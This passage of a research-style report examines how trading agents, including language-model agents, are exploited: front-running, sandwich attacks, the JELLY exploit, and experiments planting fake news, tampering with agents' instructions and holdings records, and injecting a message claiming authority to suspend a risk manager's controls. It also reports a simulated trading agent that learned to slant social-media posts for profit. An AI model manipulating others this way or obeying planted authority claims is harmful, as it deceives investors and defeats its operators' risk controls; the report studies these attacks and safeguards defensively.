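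The 3% figure is a weak basis for calling the system resistant to manipulation. The calculation assumes that the leader's trades stay the same whether or not anyone copies them, but a manipulator waits for copiers to buy and then sells to them. It also assumes a single copier. In the example above, a second copier would have paid 17.86 SOL for the same 100,000 coins.

### When outsiders can predict the strategy

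A copier loses by trading after the wallet it follows. An agent can also lose if outsiders predict its trades and trade before it. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen et al., 2026) argues that when a group of investors shares a trading algorithm, outsiders take part of its profit if the algorithm is public, and insiders can do the same if it is secret.

An outsider can predict a public algorithm's trades by running a copy of it on the same data, even without understanding how it works. If the copy decides to buy, the outsider can buy first and either keep the asset, which amounts to stealing the strategy, or sell it right after the agent's purchase raises the price, which is called a sandwich attack. Sending the agent's order through a private channel doesn't help much when outsiders can already predict it.

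The obvious defence is a strict price limit, which Fábrega and colleagues show works perfectly in a single encounter but can fail in repeated ones. If a fund refuses to pay more than the current price, anyone who buys first cancels the fund's trade and gains nothing. But suppose each trade is worth $100 to the fund, and an outsider has committed to blocking all its future trades unless it loosens its limit enough to give up $20 each time. A fund that agrees earns $80 on every trade, while one that refuses earns $100 once and then nothing.

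Blocking trades costs money, so for the threat to be convincing, an outsider must commit to it in advance, perhaps through a program on the blockchain. The model also treats all outsiders as one. The threat is less convincing if many outsiders compete, because one may pay to punish the fund while another collects the $20.

The researchers tested the argument by adding a simulated fund and a front-runner to Uniswap's recorded market between June 2024 and July 2025. The fund knew future prices perfectly and never paid more than its next forecast. They ran 3,072 combinations of settings, and the front-runner reduced the fund's profit in all of them. In one typical set-up, the fund started with 300 ETH:

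| What the front-runner knew and did | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|
| Knew the algorithm and copied its trades one block earlier | Front-runner took nearly all the profit the fund would have made |
| Knew the algorithm and sandwiched its trades | Profit fell by 27.6% |
| Knew only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale | Profit fell by 17.8% |

In the last case, an insider leaked a single bit of information ten blocks before each scheduled trade. The front-runner did not know the trade's size or whether it would go ahead, and lost money on some attempts. It still did almost two thirds as much damage as a front-runner with full information.

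Perfect forecasts make copying look safer than it is, since someone who copies a real fund also copies its mistakes. Sandwiching doesn't depend on the forecast being right, so those results probably apply better to real funds. They also depend on the fund's size relative to the market, since the front-runner didn't attack when the fund's trades moved the price too little to cover the pool's fees.

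Keeping a trading algorithm secret protects it from outsiders, but investors then have to trust whoever built it. A developer who knows the next trade can profit from it personally while the fund still reports a gain, and a leak of one bit per trade would be very hard to notice. Traditional investment firms also keep their algorithms secret, but their customers have legal protections that users of most crypto funds and do-it-yourself trading tools lack. All seven AI-run crypto funds surveyed kept their algorithms secret.

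One proposed safeguard is for the fund to trade at secret, random times, but in the researchers' own test the front-runner still made a substantial profit by guessing the average gap between trades and holding its position until the fund acted. Another proposed safeguard is to reward anyone who proves a leak by predicting the fund's trades. At the standard of proof the researchers suggest, someone predicting trades that were equally likely to be purchases or sales would need 128 correct predictions in a row, which would take 64 days for a fund that trades twice a day.

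### Paying before the exit is certain

Fábrega and colleagues define secrecy by whether outsiders can predict an agent's trades, rather than whether they can read its code. The sandwich bots had little secrecy by that standard, because a few test baits revealed what would trigger a purchase even though the bots' owners had not published the code. A copy-trading agent's trigger is even easier to find, because the manipulator controls the wallet the agent follows.

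These agents also paid before they could know whether they would be able to sell. A blockchain trade can check the price at the moment it goes through, but not what will come after it in the block. According to the indictment, the bots' bundles included the condition that no purchase would go through unless the bait and the sale came right after it. The purchases went through anyway, which the defence called a contradiction in the prosecution's case. A likely explanation is that the conditions bound only the builder and no longer applied once the attacker had the separate trades. At the trial, the bots' owners said they would not have allowed the purchases if they had known what would follow, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*.

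The simulated fund fared better because it relied on a condition, a maximum price, that it could check at the moment of purchase. Front-runners took some of its profit but could not make it buy at a loss.

A sandwich bot cannot check its exit in advance in the same way, but it can limit how much it risks. By the constant-product formula, the bot that BlockSec traced could have spent 1 WETH instead of 2,454 and expected the same profit to within about two cents. When the exit failed, the bot would have lost about $2,000 instead of $5 million.

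## How easily are agents built on language models misled?

Most of the agents in the attacks described so far followed fixed rules. An agent built on a large language model can also read the news, weigh conflicting evidence and, in principle, refuse a trade because the price looks wrong. Several experiments published between December 2025 and October 2026 tested such agents against attackers. The attackers often changed the agents' decisions, but the changed decisions frequently lost no money and sometimes made a profit.

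These attackers planted false news and posts, changed how true data looked, tampered with the agents' instructions and records, or supplied invented prices. None of them moved a market by trading in it. Someone who only trades can do few of these things, so the results apply only partly to economic attacks.

### False news and posts

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an agent decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin, using 60 days of recorded data from March and April 2023. Their attack program rewrote real news stories, for example by reversing the direction of a price move or altering a profit figure. It kept only the versions that stayed close to the original and that an automated detector was unlikely to flag. Over time, it made more of the kinds of edit that had changed the agent's decisions.

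About 69% of the stories the agent then read were false, and its decision changed on 16 out of 60 days. Its return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other methods of writing false news each changed between 9 and 13 decisions, but the agent's returns rose to between 39.86% and 52.73%. When so few decisions change, one or two lucky trades can outweigh all the others.

The attack program could also add a bias to the agent's own instructions, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, which someone posting online could not do. Without this ability, the program changed 14 decisions instead of 16, and the agent earned 39.36%.

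*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger system in which several agents play different roles in a trading firm. Analysts read market data, news and posts, and researchers argue for and against buying. A trader then proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and traded Bitcoin and four large American stocks over the first quarter of 2026. The model's training data ended before then, so it could not have included those prices.

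When Na and colleagues replaced 10% of the news articles with fabricated ones, the system sold in 21.8% of the cases where the attacker wanted a sale and the system would otherwise have decided differently. The equivalent rate for purchases was 19.1%, and replacing 80% of the articles raised the purchase rate only to 30.6%.

They then worked out what one changed decision did to a $100,000 portfolio. On average, each attempt with false news left the victim $4 better off. The median successful attempt made no difference, because many changed decisions don't change what a portfolio holds. For example, switching from "hold" to "sell" has no effect when the agent owns nothing.

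A sustained campaign of false news that favoured buying did more damage. It reduced a simpler, three-analyst system's return over the quarter by 3.2 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the system combined the analysts' reports.

How the analysts' reports were combined also affected how often an attack worked. With a majority vote among the three analysts, false news almost never produced a sale (0.7% of attempts), but it produced a purchase 44.2% of the time. On 44.6% of the days when the attacker could gain a purchase, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote completed a majority. A single agent doing all the work was still easier to mislead than any of the four team designs. Across three kinds of attack aimed at purchases, the attacker succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1–48.1% against the teams.

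Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that teams did better. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and traded Apple shares on recorded data from November 2021. The attacker wrote a fixed share of the social media posts that the agents read, all of them negative. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the one-month return:

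| Share of posts from the attacker | Single agent | Three analysts and one coordinator | Three analysts, with separate coordinators for good and bad news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | −5.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 45% | −5.7 | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| 75% | −5.4 | −4.4 | −1.3 |

When the attacker's posts were positive or negative at random, the ordinary team's return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with a small model from the Chinese Qwen family, and the single agent again did worst. But the experiments covered only one stock in one month. Sua and colleagues note that negative posts could have quite different effects in a long market decline, when the pessimism might be right.

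*TradeTrap* tested two agents on a replay of October 2025 for about 100 Nasdaq stocks, with $5,000 per agent and no trading costs. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade. Real news raised the flexible agent's return from 7.81% to 11.59%, and fake news cut it to 5.26%. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.83% with fake news, which *TradeTrap* treats as a sign of stability. However, the only undisturbed returns the paper gives for that agent are 0.91% and 0.99%, from the other tests, so the fake news may have raised its return.

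The wording of a false story can matter more than its content. *Fake News, Real Crashes* covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, most of them made by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated news changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed 14%. A 30-word report that a company's chief executive had been arrested worked every time on all 15 stocks. In a test on one stock, the same report failed every time after the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording. Real breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so an agent can't simply ignore them.

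A false story is most useful to an economic attacker as a way to trigger trades. When the false stories described specific events, such as a takeover or a regulator's decision, 87% of the changed decisions went the way the story implied. A positive story typically led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock, roughly 80% of what it could afford. Someone who already owned a thinly traded stock could post such a story and sell to the agent at a raised price. The small average losses in these experiments don't show how much the agent would lose in such an attack, because it traded at recorded prices with no attacker on the other side.

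### True data in a different form

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied agents that set a seller's prices rather than trade on an exchange. Two or three simulated firms competed for 300 rounds, and a language model chose each firm's price after seeing recent prices. The attacker was a competing firm that could edit the market data reaching one rival, perhaps through a company that formats such data.

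The attacker could write a price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", list the firms in a different order, or add a comment such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand", even though demand in the simulation never changed. Lee and Park scored the firms' average profit on a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 1 is the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. A negative score means the firms earned less than under normal competition.

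| Model (two firms) | Undisturbed | Gloomy comment | Prices written in words | Firms listed by price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The gloomy comment had by far the clearest effect, but it amounts to false news. The evidence is weaker for the changes in format and order, which are the only ones that leave the data true. Each figure in the table comes from five runs, so all six of the format and order differences could be due to chance.

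Llama-8B, a small open model from Meta, seemed more sensitive to new number formats, which raised its score by an average of 1.28. But its undisturbed score differed by more than that between two sets of runs, from −1.19 in the main experiment to +0.79 in a second set that Lee and Park ran as a check. The gloomy comment lowered its score by more than 2.7 in both sets.

Larger models were not reliably safer. Among four sizes of Qwen model, the comment affected the second smallest most. The comment probably hurt the attacker too, because in two-firm markets the other firm's price moved 83–99% as much as the target's.

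A market-making agent also sets prices, so a misleading comment in its data could plausibly shift its offers. But someone who only trades can't control how a data provider writes or sorts prices.

News can also be altered in ways that a person would not notice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an attacker put look-alike letters and hidden text into one day's headlines. The attack reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70.

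### Tampered instructions and records

The largest loss in any of these experiments came from falsifying an agent's own records. *TradeTrap* compares three kinds of tampering by their effect on the one-month return:

| What the attacker changed | Flexible agent | Fixed-sequence agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reversed key parts of the instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Added invented trades to the agent's history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
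| Misreported what the agent currently held | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The last row shows that returns are a poor measure of whether an attack worked. Whenever the flexible agent checked its holdings, the false record showed that it owned none of a certain stock, so it bought more. The stock rose, and the agent made a larger profit than usual while putting up to 63% of its money into one company.

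The fixed-sequence agent's record always showed that it owned some shares, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, which is selling borrowed shares and loses money if their price rises. The agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and the market went up.

*TradeTrap* concludes that agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps are especially vulnerable to false records. But the two agents received opposite false records. The flexible agent might have lost just as heavily if its record had always shown shares to sell, and a simple bot with no language model would probably have made the same mistakes.

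Na and colleagues' most successful attack also required access to the system. They added a message to the start of the risk manager's input, claiming the authority to suspend its controls. The risk manager then made the decision the attacker wanted in 95.5% of attempts to induce a sale and 98.9% of attempts to induce a purchase. Because the risk manager made the final decision, no other agent could correct it. Even so, the average attempt cost the $100,000 portfolio only $43.

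An economic attacker cannot do any of this, but an agent can also lose track of its holdings without tampering, as happened in another part of *TradeTrap*.

### Do agents question a strange price?

In that test, the flexible agent received its prices from a hijacked tool. On October 22, the tool reported that Microsoft had fallen by 61% to $200 and Apple by 60% to $100. The agent treated the low prices as a bargain and bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day, the tool reported Microsoft at about $521 and Apple at about $258, and the agent sold everything to secure its gains. On October 24, it made no trades because it mistakenly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio.

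A person would probably have suspected an error when two of the world's largest companies lost 60% of their value in a day. But the agent had little to check the prices against, because the attack also covered its sources of social media posts. And if people really had been selling Microsoft at $200, buying would have been an excellent trade. In this test the agent accepted an extreme false price, but an economic attacker would have to move the real price that far, which is practically impossible for Microsoft.

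Agents sometimes reject data that conflicts with other data. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested agents with false technical indicators, which are figures calculated from past prices. The false indicators changed 91% of the GPT-4o-mini agent's decisions when it had been about to do nothing, but only 12% when the real indicators had already led it to decide to buy. In a small follow-up on five stocks, the false indicators never misled the larger GPT-4o.

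This kind of checking is much less useful against someone who moves the market. If an attacker buys enough to raise the price, the real indicators rise too, so the agent has no conflict to notice.

The same limit applies to a safeguard that Liu and colleagues tested. They gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices, returns and volatility, along with what had happened after similar earlier periods. The false news then changed 11 of 60 decisions instead of 16. But the false share of the agent's news also fell, from 69% to about 42%, which may explain some of the improvement.

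Suppose an attacker buys enough of a small token to push its price up by 3%, then posts a false story that a large exchange is about to list it. An agent that checks the story against recent prices finds the sudden rise that such news would cause, so the safeguard makes the story more convincing. An attacker can distort the latest price and return most, while a brief push has less effect on a long price history.

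To recognise a false price, an agent needs an estimate of value that doesn't come from the price itself. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), agents saw such an estimate in a simulated market where trades moved the price. The estimated value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. With ordinary market commentary, every order from the language models pushed the price towards the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders.

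This is the best evidence that language models could resist an economic attack. If someone had tried to push the price above its true value in that market, the agents would have sold. But the agents started with a correct estimate of that value. An agent trading a large company's shares might get a similar estimate from the company's earnings, but a new meme coin has nothing comparable.

The agents also gave up the estimate quite easily. Ross and colleagues added eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to use a lower one. Orders from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then went in the right direction only 68% of the time. The figure was 54% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%, worse than chance, for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a market made up entirely of these agents, the price was five to seven times as far from the true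 value as in the baseline.

### Are they harder to exploit than fixed-rule bots?

No experiment has tested a language-model agent and a fixed-rule bot against the same market manipulation. The closest comparison comes from Lee and Park, who included a rule-based seller that ignored the gloomy comment because it didn't read comments. A bot that reads only numbers is immune to false news, so a language-model agent would be safer overall only if it resisted other kinds of manipulation well enough to make up for this weakness.

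One possible advantage of an agent built on a language model is that its reactions are harder for an outsider to work out. The two Norwegian day traders could work out the Timber Hill robot's reactions just by watching how it moved its prices. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the success rate of fabricated news varied by stock, from about 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In another test, attacks succeeded 70% of the time against an agent with instructions to trade aggressively and 28% of the time against one with instructions to be conservative. Sua and colleagues' random posts made GPT-4o-mini more optimistic about Apple and the Qwen model more pessimistic.

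An agent's reaction can still be repeatable even when it is hard to guess. *Fake News, Real Crashes* reports 150 runs of its agent on unaltered data, with a little randomness switched on, in which the agent made the same decision about each stock every time. When Na and colleagues repeated their attacks, the success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Anyone can rent GPT-4o-mini, so an attacker who learned or guessed an agent's instructions could rehearse an attack on a copy, much as the outsiders in Fábrega and colleagues' work run a copy of a public algorithm.

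Different models may also share habits, which would let an attacker use one trick on many agents. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and looked at the part of each model's trades that mispricing didn't explain. The more capable two models were, the more alike this part tended to be, whether or not the same company had made them. The finding is tentative because it rests on only seven models. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise treats similar strategies as a plausible risk of similar training. Wang and Saxena report that the models they tested shared a simpler habit of selling their entire position in a single order.

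More capable agents have not clearly been harder to mislead. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, ignored false reports of an executive's arrest or resignation for the two stocks where it had planned no trade. For three others, the reports changed its decision between 33% and 100% of the time. The false indicators also misled it in 60% of attempts, although they had never misled GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false story labelled as adversarial, but 46% of the same stories worked when they looked like ordinary headlines. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

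*Fake News, Real Crashes* points out that agents that call a language model several times can take minutes over each decision. An attacker who wants such an agent to buy at a raised price may therefore have to keep the price up for minutes, which gives arbitrageurs time to push it back down. But a slow agent that leaves offers in an order book cannot withdraw them quickly when the market moves, so faster traders can buy or sell at its outdated prices.

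Trained models that don't use language aren't a safe alternative, as the attacks by Nehemya and colleagues and by Miot showed. None of the experiments on language-model agents used small real orders like Miot's, although any trader could place them.

Good judgment also can't protect an agent once it has sent its order. A language model that correctly identifies a good investment will still overpay for it in a sandwich attack if the order has no slippage limit.

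## Can an attacker profit by setting off many agents at once?

An agent that manages a few thousand dollars for one customer is rarely worth attacking. Moving the price costs the same however many agents react, and one small order adds little to the attacker's gains. If hundreds of agents react to the same move, the attacker pays to move the price once and profits from all of their orders. This works even if the agents don't communicate, as long as they follow similar rules or run on similar language models.

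### Selling to trend followers

Take the earlier market in which each share bought raises a $100 price by a tenth of a cent, and buying and selling back 1,000 shares in ten equal orders loses $100. Now suppose that 20 agents each buy 100 shares once the price has risen by 1%:

1. The attacker buys 1,000 shares at an average of $100.55, which raises the price to $101.
2. The agents buy 2,000 shares between them and raise the price to $103.
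3. The attacker sells the 1,000 shares at an average of $102.45 and makes $1,900.
4. The price is now $102. If the agents sell too, it returns to $100 and they lose $2,200 between them.

Each agent's purchase raises the price at which the attacker sells by ten cents, which earns the attacker another $100 on 1,000 shares. The agents don't all need the same trigger. If ten of them wait for a 2% rise, the other ten's purchases cause it. As in a sandwich attack, though, the attacker has to sell before anyone else does.

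This is an old idea in economics. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) considers markets where some traders buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Better-informed speculators can profit by buying ahead of these trend followers. If this early buying triggers the trend followers, adding more of these speculators can make prices swing more. The traders best placed to correct a false price may therefore prefer to buy and sell later.

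An attacker won't always profit by setting off many agents at once. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) extends the model of positive feedback trading with more trading dates and an extra piece of news, and examines when speculators steady the price and when they destabilise it.

### Speculators that learned to build bubbles

Trading software may be able to find this strategy without anyone programming it in. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton business school, with Yan Ji, simulated a market with three main groups: a few speculators with information about an asset's value, investors who follow trends, and arbitrageurs who can only partly correct the price. The speculators were reinforcement-learning programs, which try different actions and learn to favour the profitable ones.

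Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the programs in this study could anticipate how a trade would change the conditions they would face later. A basic program only reacts to what has happened, by keeping a table of the profit it expects from each action in each market condition and updating it after every trade. The ability to anticipate matters here because buying at ever higher prices only makes sense as preparation for selling.

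After a real rise in the asset's value, the programs together bought enough to push the price well above the new value. They then sold gradually until the price came back down, and profited at the expense of the trend followers.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles to speculators coordinating on a bubble. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator that abandoned it. The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by following rules based on whether the price had crossed certain thresholds.

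In this simulation the attackers gained, though they settled on this strategy only when trend following was strong. Goldstein gives no figures for the profits or the size of the bubbles. The attackers also had genuine information, so part of each price rise was justified. An attacker without such information would have to pay to drive the whole rise.

Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs "do not know the difference" between an experiment and a real market. That is reasonable for the speculators, but it doesn't show that real markets contain enough trend followers, or that they would keep following trends after losing money this way.

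A learning program can also influence other traders through what they read. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulation in which a trading agent controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed. The agent learned to slant the posts and increased its profit.

### Forcing agents to sell

An agent that bought with borrowed money may have to sell whether or not its rule follows trends. Suppose five agents in the same $100 market hold 1,000 shares each, and their lenders will sell the shares if the price falls to $98, $97, $96, $95 and $94 respectively.

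1. The attacker borrows 2,000 shares and sells them in orders of 100, at an average of $98.95. The price falls to $98.
2. The first agent's lender sells its 1,000 shares, which lowers the price to $97. That triggers the second sale, and so on until the price is $93.
3. The attacker buys 2,000 shares at an average of $94.05, returns them to their owner and makes $9,800.

Without the forced sales, the attacker would have lost $200. The cascade continues only while each sale moves the price far enough to trigger the next. If the second agent's trigger had been $96.50, the selling would have stopped at $97 and the attacker would have made $1,800.

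Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) showed in *Predatory Trading* why other traders may make such a cascade worse. In their model, when a large trader has to sell, other traders sell too, and buy only after the price has fallen further. These predators can even force a solvent trader to sell. Predation is profitable if the market is illiquid and the victim's position is large compared with what the other traders are able to buy. It is fiercest when there are few predators.

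The paper distinguishes three values of a large holding. The five agents' 5,000 shares have a paper value of $500,000, calculated at the starting price. Their orderly liquidation value is $487,250, which the owners would receive if they sold quietly in orders of 100. Their distressed liquidation value is $477,250, which the owners receive in the attack. The $10,000 difference between the two liquidation values equals the attacker's profit plus the $200 cost of the round trip.

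The predators' profit is a theoretical result, and the paper's evidence from real markets is anecdotal. In the stock market crash of 1987, for example, many institutions followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling as prices fell. According to an official report that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, other firms sold in anticipation of those sales, and their selling set off more sales by the institutions.

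### The vault that inherited a losing bet

An attacker can also make an agent take over a bad position. Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange for perpetual futures, lets customers deposit money in a shared vault called HLP, whose software makes markets and handles liquidations. When a customer's collateral falls below two thirds of the required minimum, the vault takes over the position and tries to close it, according to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025).

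On March 26, 2025, someone used this rule to give the vault a large bet against JELLY, a meme coin whose entire supply was worth about $10 million:

1. Three accounts deposited a total of $7.17 million. One bet $4.1 million on a fall in JELLY's price, and the others bet $2.15 million and $1.9 million on a rise, by the count in Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025). The bets almost cancelled out.
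2. The account betting on a fall withdrew collateral until its position was due for liquidation. There were too few offers in the order book to close it, so the vault took it over.
3. A buyer on outside exchanges drove JELLY's price up by about 250%. The vault's losses mounted while the two accounts betting on a rise gained.

The accounts differ on some details. OAK Research puts the bet on a fall at $4.5 million, and Arkham attributes the bet's liquidation to the rising price rather than to withdrawn collateral. Either way, the vault had to cover any price rise on 392 million coins (FXStreet, 2025). To close that position, it would have had to buy JELLY futures worth almost half of the coin's total value, which would have pushed the price up further. Other traders saw this and also bet on a rise, much as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model predicts.

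The vault's paper loss peaked at $13.5 million, according to CoinDesk (2025). Hyperliquid had a safeguard that was supposed to cover such a loss by closing winning positions on the other side. It never triggered because it compared the loss with the assets of the whole vault instead of the assets of the part that handled liquidations.

The validators who run Hyperliquid's blockchain then voted to override the market price and close every JELLY position at $0.0095. This turned the vault's loss into a gain of about $700,000. The attackers had withdrawn $6.26 million and had roughly $900,000 left on the exchange. They lost very little there if they could recover that money, and about $900,000 if they couldn't. Neither figure includes what they made or lost on JELLY bought elsewhere, so it's unclear whether they profited overall.

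Lim reports in *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* that Hyperliquid later paid customers who had bet on a rise as if their positions had closed at $0.037555. It excluded the accounts it had linked to the attack. If the vault had also settled at that price, it would have lost about $10.3 million. The attack had beaten the vault's rule, but it failed because people stepped in and changed the price.

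### Fifteen designs for language-model agents

The JELLY attack had one large victim. Wang and Saxena studied what could happen if hundreds of small agents built on language models held the same stock. Their project, FARSIGHT, combines a review of published designs, a test of three models and a simulated market.

The review rated 15 academic designs, selected from 127 papers, on nine measures. Four of these measured whether the agent would anticipate a crash, react in time, limit its losses and recover. No design earned full marks on any of the four. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none described both recording where a news item came from and confirming it with a second source. TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

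Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or position cap outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the automatic loss limit that its paper described.

These findings concern seven research prototypes, none of which could send an order to a broker. Someone who connects one to a real account might add the missing limits. The exact ratings are also debatable, since 53% of the researchers' judgments differed from those of a language model that repeated the assessment.

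### Similar reactions to news, different reactions to prices

Wang and Saxena then gave three models the same trading decision 324 times each. Each time, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, saw recent prices, and could buy, sell or hold. In half the cases, it also saw an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts.

| Model | Sold after the false report | Without the report |
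|---|---:|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold after large falls if already losing money (89% of the time after a 6% fall) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought after falls, but sometimes sold if already losing money |

Nearly every sale after the report covered all 300 shares.

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models always sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had briefly cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after a 2013 tweet from a hacked news agency account, which reported explosions at the White House, and after a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held in these two cases, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

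Gemini's response to the 2013 tweet depended on whether it recognised the tweet. It sold 28% of the time when the text named Barack Obama, and often wrote that the tweet was a known hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Recognising old hoaxes offers little protection, because an attacker would write a new story.

An attacker who plants a convincing story could therefore expect many agents to sell, whichever of these models they use. If the attacker only moved the price, the models would react very differently. The same fall that made DeepSeek sell could make Gemini buy and have no effect on Luna.

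Other research is also divided on how alike such agents are. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. But in *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. They found that language models held differing beliefs, which weakened their coordination. Simpler learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

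### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena simulated how shared reactions could affect a stock's price over one hour of trading. The stock's true value stayed at $100, and traders who knew this value bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below it. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the probabilities measured in the test.

These numbers largely explain the results. Someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price settles about $2.50 below the true value. Together, 400 agents hold the same number of shares, but after a false headline they try to sell within about four minutes. One agent in 15 doesn't see the headline, so the rest try to sell about 470 shares a second, enough to lower the price by almost $6 if the orders arrive evenly. They arrive unevenly, and the simulated market becomes less liquid as prices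 swing more. The deepest fall averaged 9.6%.

The headline produced a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it produced a crash in every run, whichever model the agents used.

The researchers also tested two shocks that involved no false news: the sale of 120,000 shares, and a larger sale that lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents, about as much as the brief US market crash of May 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

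| Safeguards | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The increase from 9.2% to 17.3% depends heavily on the model. The same number of Gemini agents deepened the crash to only 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

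The automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. It removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and most of their effect after the headline. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. This kept agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed because agents sold before they had lost anything.

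The loss limit worked because it did not sell the agent's shares. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The rule was meant to protect each agent, but each sale triggered others, as in the example with five lenders, and turned a moderate fall into a collapse.

US stock exchanges have their own safeguard, which pauses trading in a large stock if, for 15 seconds, its price stays 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. It paused trading in none of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold over several minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

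### How much depends on the simulated market

In the simulation, every agent holds the same fairly illiquid stock, takes equally long to decide, and sells its whole position in a single order. When the researchers gave the agents different decision intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Mixing the three models did very little to prevent crashes.

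Crashing a more liquid market takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood's customers have opened for their own agents, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

### Would the attacker make money?

A crash can cost an agent's owner a lot of money without earning an attacker anything. Wang and Saxena point out that someone who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would profit, but they measured the investors' losses rather than the attacker's gain.

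The market's rules allow a rough estimate of the attacker's profit. Suppose an attacker sells 40,000 borrowed shares over the ten minutes before the headline and buys them back over the four minutes in which 400 agents are selling. If orders arrive evenly, the attacker sells at about $99.17 on average and buys at about $96.25. The profit is about $117,000, before the cost of borrowing the shares. A larger short position would earn less, because buying it back would support the price.

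In the original runs, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $620,000. Even with an attacker in the market, most of the money the owners lost would go to the traders who bought the cheap shares.

That attack needs a false story. Setting off the DeepSeek agents by trading alone is harder, because the attacker must first push the price down. Selling 120,000 shares at about $2.50 below their true value gives up about $300,000. To profit, the attacker would have to buy back the same number at an even lower price. The agents own only 120,000 shares in total, and the traders who know the true value would be competing to buy them. The agents' selling would make the price fall much further, but the attacker could still lose money.

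## Why does testing the code miss these attacks?

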